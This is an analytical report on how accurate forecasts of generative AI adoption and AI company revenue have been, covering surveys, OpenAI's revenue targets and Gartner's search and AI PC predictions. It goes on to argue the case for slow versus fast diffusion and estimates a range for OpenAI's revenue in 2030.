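Survey estimates of how many Americans use generative AI vary too much to show whether eMarketer's forecast for 2025 was too high or too low. The forecast was 34.0% of the population, which is about 38% of internet users. The table compares it with three surveys from 2025. The ratios are approximate because the surveys cover different age groups and none measures monthly use.

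| Survey | People covered | Share using generative AI | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forrester | online adults | 38% | 1.0 |
| S&P Global | adults who use the internet | 46% | 0.8 |
| Economists' survey published by the St. Louis Fed | adults aged 18 to 64 | 55% | 0.7 |

Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* counts people who say they have used generative AI, so the share using it every month must have been lower, and the forecast was too high by that survey. S&P Global's *Adoption of generative AI tools is skyrocketing in the US* (2025) shows that the share of people who report using at least one tool nearly doubled in 18 months. The economists' survey leaves out people over 64, who use AI less.

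The people surveyed may also have disagreed about what counts as using generative AI. Some may not have counted reading an AI summary above search results.

### Whether Google will overtake ChatGPT

eMarketer's forecasts of which company would lead have changed much faster than its forecasts of total use. In July 2025, eMarketer's *GenAI User Forecast 2025* (2025) expected ChatGPT to "maintain dominance". By January 2026 its analysts were discussing why Google might overtake OpenAI that year, in a podcast episode called eMarketer's *The Great BTN Bake (Take) Off*. eMarketer's *US GenAI Consumer Adoption Forecast H1 2026* (2026) then predicted that Google would have more AI users in 2027. The firm kept that date when it revised its forecast on 13 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *AI Generational Shift Gives Media Buyers New Demographics* (2026).

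Whether this comes true will depend heavily on who counts as a Google AI user. Google offers both a separate chatbot, Gemini, and AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine. In April, eMarketer (2026) used a definition that excludes AI embedded in search engines, such as Google's search summaries. In June, eMarketer's *Generative AI Users* (2026) explicitly counted AI Mode. Under the June definition, someone who asks AI Mode one question a month is a user, as is someone who talks to ChatGPT every day. eMarketer expects OpenAI's users to remain more engaged.

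The October revision also forecast that women and older people would drive growth. In 2023, eMarketer had estimated that American men using generative AI outnumbered women by about two to one, and expected the gap to narrow somewhat. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people with typically female names accounted for most ChatGPT use worldwide. The two figures cover different populations, but the gap has probably narrowed more than eMarketer expected.

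### Revenue forecasts

In late 2022, OpenAI told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue in 2024, Reuters reported at the time. Its 2024 revenue was far higher, at about $3.7 billion. OpenAI made the forecast around the time of ChatGPT's launch, when it had little evidence of what people would pay for.

Most of the recent revenue figures for AI companies are annualised, also called run rates. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, explains that companies extrapolate twelve months of revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell her which method it uses.

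The method matters a great deal when revenue is growing quickly. According to the investment research firm Sacra, OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $26.8 billion a year, and its annualised revenue in July was $40 billion.

The most wide-ranging comparison of recent AI forecasts with results is the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and its rival Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it was already $100 billion in July.

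Sacra's figure for OpenAI would leave about $60 billion of that for Anthropic. Using OpenAI's annualised second-quarter revenue instead of its July figure would put the total at about $87 billion, just below the forecast. By the autumn, the total was above $90 billion by either method. Todd put Anthropic at around $65 billion in September, and OpenAI was at roughly $50 billion.

The table adds three of OpenAI's own forecasts that the press reported. The first three rows give full-year revenue and the others give annualised revenue.

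| Forecast | Revenue | Actual number | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, late 2022 | $1 billion in 2024 | $3.7 billion | 0.27 |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | $11.6 billion in 2025 | $13.1 billion | 0.89 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $29.4 billion in 2026 | probably about $35 billion | about 0.8 |
| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | $65 billion | 0.58 |
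| Superforecasters | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | about $115 billion | about 0.8 |
| Todd | $225 billion at the end of 2026 | about $115 billion | about 2 |

The $35 billion is OpenAI's reported revenue for the first half of 2026 plus an estimate for the second half based on its run rates. The $115 billion is based on the assumption that Anthropic's annualised revenue has not changed since September. If it has grown, the superforecasters' ratio is lower and Todd's is closer to 1. Todd's forecast was for "frontier revenue", which may cover more companies than these two.

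*AI 2027* describes AI taking over research and the economy unusually fast, and many readers thought it far-fetched. It still underestimated the leading company's revenue by more than 40%. Its authors considered the scenario the single most likely course of events, but their median forecast was slower and would probably have underestimated revenue by more.

Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Most of his evidence comes from forecasts of test scores, which measure what AI systems can do, not how many people use them. His evidence on adoption and spending is thinner, and his own revenue forecast was too high. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far.

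His rule of thumb is that when AI company leaders expect something within six months, it takes between six and 18 months. OpenAI allowed 13 months for ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users and took about 20, which fits the rule fairly well.

### How OpenAI fell short while the total beat the forecast

In October 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than expected. Investor documents seen by the Financial Times put annualised revenue at almost $50 billion at the end of September. The higher figure came from estimates that had circulated in the media, as Blake (2026) points out in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, and Blake considers the gap a matter of methodology. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI inquiète Wall Street*, treated it as a disappointment for the markets. Outsiders had overestimated OpenAI's revenue by about 40%, but this is not evidence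 that the company missed its own plan.

Better evidence of a missed forecast came in December. OpenAI's annualised revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below what the company had expected, according to Forlini's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That implies OpenAI had expected about $62 billion, a forecast ratio of 1.25. The company had also reportedly missed revenue targets early in the year. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and OpenAI says its business revenue doubled in the third quarter.

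Competition from OpenAI's rivals explains part of the shortfall. Nolan's *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's lead among individual users was already shrinking at the beginning of the year. Sensor Tower estimated that in May ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini had 662 million and Anthropic's Claude had 245 million, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). ChatGPT had a record number of users, but its share had fallen to 46.4%. Many people use more than one chatbot, so a falling share does not mean that users are leaving.

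Claude had less than a quarter as many users as ChatGPT, but Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI by September. Forlini attributes Anthropic's strong revenue to businesses that pay for access to its models. A forecaster who looked only at user numbers would have expected OpenAI to have more revenue.

As with smartphone systems and social networks, customers who switch companies do not change the total. Suppose OpenAI had reached the $62 billion it expected. The total would still be about $115 billion if the extra $12 billion had all come from Anthropic's customers, or about $127 billion if it had all been new spending. Both are well above the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion.

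Some forecasts were also much harder to meet than others. OpenAI's 2026 revenue will probably exceed the company's March 2025 forecast by about a fifth, even if revenue stays flat in December. But the company missed a higher expectation, probably formed after revenue had grown quickly. Disney+ similarly beat its first subscriber target but missed the raised one.

OpenAI forecast the sources of its revenue more accurately. Earlier in 2026, it said that businesses provided more than 40% of its revenue and would match consumers by the end of the year. Businesses were providing more than half by August, according to Sacra. Weak growth in consumer revenue may therefore explain some of the shortfall.

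OpenAI had over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report citing Bloomberg, gives more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users in early December. Total weekly users grew by only about a third over the same period, so a forecast of paying users that assumed their share would stay constant would have been too low.

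### AI at work

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions about AI. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of that year. The actual figure was 5.7%, giving a forecast ratio of 0.70.

These forecasters probably underestimated how much people were already using AI. The economists' survey published by the St. Louis Fed found that Americans used generative AI in 4.1% of working hours in November 2024 and in the same 5.7% in August 2025. If the panel was forecasting this series, an answer of 4% meant no growth in over a year, and usage had already reached 5.7% at about the time Todd joined.

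eMarketer's forecast for the same year was too high. In 2023, eMarketer's *How generative AI is transforming the workplace* predicted that 26.6% of American internet users would use generative AI at work at least monthly in 2025. That is about 83 million people, or half of everyone with a job. The economists' survey found that about 37% of workers used it for their jobs in August 2025, or roughly 60 million people, which gives a ratio of about 1.4.

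In 2023 eMarketer expected growth in AI use to come largely from work, as companies built AI into their software. But in the economists' survey, the share of adults using generative AI outside work rose by almost 13 percentage points in the year to August 2025, while the share of workers using it for their jobs rose by about four. This could explain how a forecast might be fairly accurate for total use but too high for use at work.

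Businesses have also forecast their own use of AI. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of them whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services, and whether they expect to in the next six months. In February 2024, 5.4% were using it, and about 6.6% expected to be using it by early autumn. The share that autumn was about 6%, so the forecast ratio was roughly 1.1, but use had grown by about half of the expected 1.2 percentage points.

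Managers decide whether their companies adopt AI, so these expectations are partly plans, which often take longer than six months to carry out. Adoption later sped up, and 9.7% of businesses were using AI by August 2025.

Near the end of 2025, the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The reported share rose to about 17%, largely because of the new wording. A business that said in mid-2025 that it would not be using AI in six months could therefore appear wrong only because the question had changed.

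The Census figures are much lower than the 37% of workers who used AI for their jobs. The Census survey gives a shop with two employees the same weight as a company with 10,000, and most American businesses are small. Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing. A forecast that "a tenth of the economy" would be using AI in 2025 could be nearly right for businesses and far too low for workers.

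### Gartner's forecasts of search and AI computers

In February 2024 Gartner predicted that search engine volume would fall 25% by 2026 as people used chatbots instead. The fall has not happened. Google, which handles about nine in ten searches worldwide, said that people used its search engine more in the last quarter of 2025 than ever before. If total searches have only stayed level since 2024, Gartner's forecast was 0.75 times the actual number.

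Some early evidence supported Gartner's view. In May 2025, an Apple executive testified that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time the previous month. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements could be true, because people also search in Google's own app.

Gartner predicted a fall in traditional search, which might not include questions typed into Google's AI Mode. But even if the total number of searches had not grown, a quarter of them would have had to move to AI Mode for the forecast to be right.

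Gartner seems to have overestimated how much people would replace search engines with chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people started using ChatGPT but kept using Google, much as households in the 1990s bought mobile phones and kept their fixed lines. Google also added a chatbot to its search engine, so people could search in a new way without leaving Google.

Gartner's forecasts for AI PCs, which have a special chip for running AI software on the machine itself, were also too high. In early 2024, Gartner expected manufacturers to ship 54.5 million that year, 1.4 times the roughly 38 million it later estimated they had shipped. In September 2024, it forecast 114 million for 2025, or 43% of all PCs. By August 2025, it had cut that forecast to about 78 million, or 31%, which made the earlier forecast 1.5 times the later one.

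AI PC shipments, like shipments of 3D televisions, are a poor measure of use. ChatGPT runs in OpenAI's data centres, so it works just as well on a computer without an AI chip.

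## What past errors imply for forecasts of AI diffusion

"AI adoption" can mean using a free chatbot, paying for a subscription, building an AI system into an organisation's work, or using a physical device such as a robot or a driverless taxi. Each resembles different earlier products, so a forecaster who uses one reference class for all four will probably be badly wrong about some of them.

### Reference classes for AI

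A free chatbot runs on a device people already own, so the best comparison is with earlier free services, such as social networks. The share of American adults who have a smartphone, 91%, is a rough upper limit on chatbot use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Use ranged from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. It had risen by 11 percentage points in both groups, so it had probably not reached its limit even among the youngest adults.

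The ceiling also depends on how often someone must use a chatbot to count as a user. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports a technology trade association's survey in which 75% of adults had used generative AI at least once and 30% used it daily.

For paid subscriptions, music streaming is a better comparison than Netflix, because people can listen to music free with advertisements. About 40% of Spotify's users pay. For ChatGPT, the share is roughly 8%, based on more than 100 million paying users and 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT's share could rise a long way, but Spotify deliberately makes its free version inconvenient on phones. If OpenAI keeps improving free ChatGPT to compete with Google, most people may never have a reason to pay.

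Workplace AI has more in common with office computers and factory electrification than with any consumer product. The employer decides what to buy, and the benefit depends on how the employer reorganises the work.

Home robots are new household devices, most of which stay rare. Driverless taxis are different because the passenger doesn't buy a device. Their natural market is people who already take taxis, and in a 2018 Pew survey, 36% of American adults said they had used a ride-hailing app. How quickly driverless taxis reach those people depends mainly on how many vehicles companies build and which cities allow them.

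### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the models improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them, and think each has its own speed limit. A company can release a chatbot to everyone at once, but people still need time to change their habits and learn what it gets wrong.

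Safety is one of these limits. The two computer scientists had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex systems can fail in ways that are hard to spot beforehand. A sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the tool look accurate in the tests but didn't help it detect new cases.

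The pace at which organisations change is another limit. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity still had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by electrifying existing factories. The large gains came when they redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. By analogy, a company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its old procedures may not gain much.

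*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, fits this account. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI averaged only 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. However, the survey covered a period when AI models were much weaker, so it is limited evidence about what better ones will do.

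The safety argument may also apply less to chatbots than to the older systems. A hospital has to buy and install a sepsis tool, while a doctor can ask a chatbot a question without anyone's approval. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

### The case for fast diffusion

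The strongest evidence for fast diffusion comes from a survey of working-age Americans by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which the St. Louis Fed publishes. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, they found that nearly 40% of adults under 65 had used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer after three, according to Harvard Gazette (2024). Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents the survey's results, says generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the personal computer took.

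The table combines the tracker's August 2026 figures with earlier ones from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

| Survey | Adults aged 18–64 using generative AI | Workers using it for their jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
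| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

The fall in AI use at work in the latest survey is hard to interpret. Each survey covers about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would not usually produce a drop of nearly five percentage points. But the economists have revised their estimate for August 2024 from 28% to 33.3%, so revisions can be as large as the fall. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one research team found use at work declining while Gallup found it still rising.

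Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison with the personal computer because computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free, and because it ignores how much people use each product. They point out that most people used AI infrequently. Adoption was 40% in August 2024, but the economists themselves estimated that people used AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Later results partly support this objection. People used generative AI in 5.3% of working hours in August 2026, down from 5.7% a year earlier, although more people were using it. Heavy use is also concentrated among a few workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults for *AI and Time at Work* (2026) and found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours that workers said AI saved them.

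People may use AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupation. Two-fifths of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but none exceeded 70%, which means many people were not using AI for tasks that others in similar jobs used it for. Workers whose jobs included tasks where AI was common were also more likely to use it for their other tasks. The economists think people may learn to use AI where it is clearly helpful and then find other uses, though the pattern could also arise because some people like new technology.

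Another argument for fast diffusion is that a product that keeps improving has no fixed limit on how many people will adopt it. Mobile phone adoption passed its apparent limits as phones became cheaper and networks improved, and AI models are improving faster than phones did. Someone who found a chatbot useless in 2024 might find the 2026 version very useful.

However, virtual reality headsets also improved a great deal and remained uncommon. Improvement raises the limit on adoption only if it removes the reason people weren't using the product. Population still limits the number of AI users, though not how much each one uses AI or spends on it.

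### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides can accept that most people in rich countries will use a chatbot, so user counts can't settle the disagreement. The figures in the next table are one interpretation of what each side's arguments imply, and neither side has committed to them.

| Measure in the United States | Latest figure | Slow diffusion, by 2030 | Fast diffusion, by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
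| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 5.3% | under 10% | 18% or more |
| Highest adoption rate for any task | under 70% | still under 80% | over 90% for many tasks |
| Executives reporting any effect on productivity | about 10% | a minority | a large majority |

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. Reaching that from 5.3% would take growth of about a third each year. If the share instead kept rising by the same average number of percentage points a year as it has since November 2024, it would reach only about 8%.

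Correcting the panel's 2030 forecast for past errors could raise or lower it. The panel's forecast for 2025 was 0.70 times the actual figure. If its 2030 forecast is too low by the same ratio, the actual figure will be 26%. eMarketer's forecast of AI use at work was about 1.4 times the actual figure, and an error of that size would put the 2030 figure at 13%. The panel's 2025 forecast looked only a few months ahead, so it is weak evidence of how large the error will be over several years.

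The most informative data would track AI use on the same tasks before and after the release of a much better model. If use jumped within months, product quality had been holding people back. If use hardly changed until employers reorganised the work, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better explanation. That result would still not fully answer the AI Futures Project's claim, which is about systems more advanced than today's.

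### Where consumer history may not carry over

Businesses buy much of the AI sold, and one purchase can give thousands of employees access at once. Adoption can therefore rise in jumps, and the measured rate depends heavily on what counts as an adopter. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts adoption at the end of 2025 at about 18% of firms and 41% of workers. In a third survey in the same note, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to TechInformed.

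Computing capacity also limits how much AI companies can sell. Every chatbot answer uses expensive chips and electricity, whereas a streaming service can add a viewer at little cost. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in February to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A July presentation gave $856 billion, though that figure may have included more kinds of infrastructure. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in from 2026 to 2030, so its growth depends on investors and partners continuing to fund it.

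A shortage of capacity can look like a lack of demand, as it did with Hong Kong's mobile networks in the early 1990s. Such a shortage probably does not explain why OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn of 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says that insiders blamed customers for not increasing their spending, which suggests that the cause was weak demand.

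Software agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, may also use AI without a person deciding to use it each time. An agent that compares insurance policies for one customer might send hundreds of requests to several companies' models. Revenue and computing use could then grow quickly even if the number of human users stayed flat. The size of the population doesn't limit this kind of use, just as it didn't limit DoCoMo's prediction of 500% mobile penetration.

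### A range for OpenAI's revenue in 2030

In February 2026 OpenAI was projecting revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). By July it expected about $36 billion for 2026, so reaching $280 billion would take average growth of 67% a year for four years. Revenue has recently grown faster than that, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But growth can be uneven, as the flat autumn shows.

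The simplest way to use past errors is to divide the projection by the forecast ratios of earlier company targets. If OpenAI's projection has a ratio of 2, for example, revenue will be $140 billion. The middle estimates in the table use the geometric mean of the ratios.

| Reference class | Forecast ratios | Revenue in 2030 | Middle estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Streaming services' first targets | 0.39–0.96 | $290–720 billion | $420 billion |
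| Streaming services' raised targets | 0.98–1.30 | $215–285 billion | $250 billion |
| Twitter's revenue and user targets for 2013 | 2.3–4.1 | $70–120 billion | $90 billion |
| OpenAI's full-year revenue forecasts | 0.27–0.89 | $315 billion–$1.0 trillion | $485 billion |

The choice of reference class matters far more than the spread within most classes. The raised streaming targets are a better match than OpenAI's record, because the companies set them after seeing strong early sales, whereas OpenAI's ratio of 0.27 comes from a forecast it made around ChatGPT's launch. However, nearly all of these targets count subscribers, and revenue also depends on price.

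There is a more serious problem with the raised targets. Disney expected the number of Disney+ subscribers to grow 2.8-fold, while OpenAI expects its revenue to grow almost eightfold. A company that expects more growth can miss by more, so it makes sense to compare growth rates:

s = ln(a/b) / ln(f/b)

Here b is the starting level, f is the forecast and a is the actual number. If s is 1, the forecast was exactly right, and if it is 0.5, the continuous growth rate was half the one forecast. Applying s to OpenAI's projection gives revenue in 2030 of:

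36 × (280/36)^s billion dollars

| Earlier target | Forecast growth | Actual growth | s | OpenAI's revenue in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disney+ with Hotstar, set in 2020 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.58 | $119 billion |
| Twitter's users, set in 2009 | 40-fold | 9.6-fold | 0.61 | $127 billion |
| OpenAI's 2026 revenue, set in 2025 | 7.9-fold | about 9.5-fold | 1.08 | $333 billion |

Disney's target looked much more accurate than Twitter's by the simple ratio, but by this measure the two were almost equally optimistic. A range of roughly $120 billion to $330 billion seems reasonable, although three cases are far too few to attach a probability to it. OpenAI's projection is in the upper half of that range, and even $120 billion would require growth of about 35% a year.

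The July presentation raised the 2030 projection to $350 billion, which changes the range to about $135 billion to $425 billion. The bottom of the range rises much less than the projection did, because a more ambitious target can be missed by more.

OpenAI expects its annual advertising revenue to grow from $2.5 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Facebook's advertising revenue took about ten years to grow by the same amount. OpenAI already has more users than Facebook had at the start of that decade, but $100 billion would be about $83 a year for each of ChatGPT's current weekly users. Meta earned roughly $55 in 2025 for each person who used its apps daily, after nearly two decades of selling advertisements.
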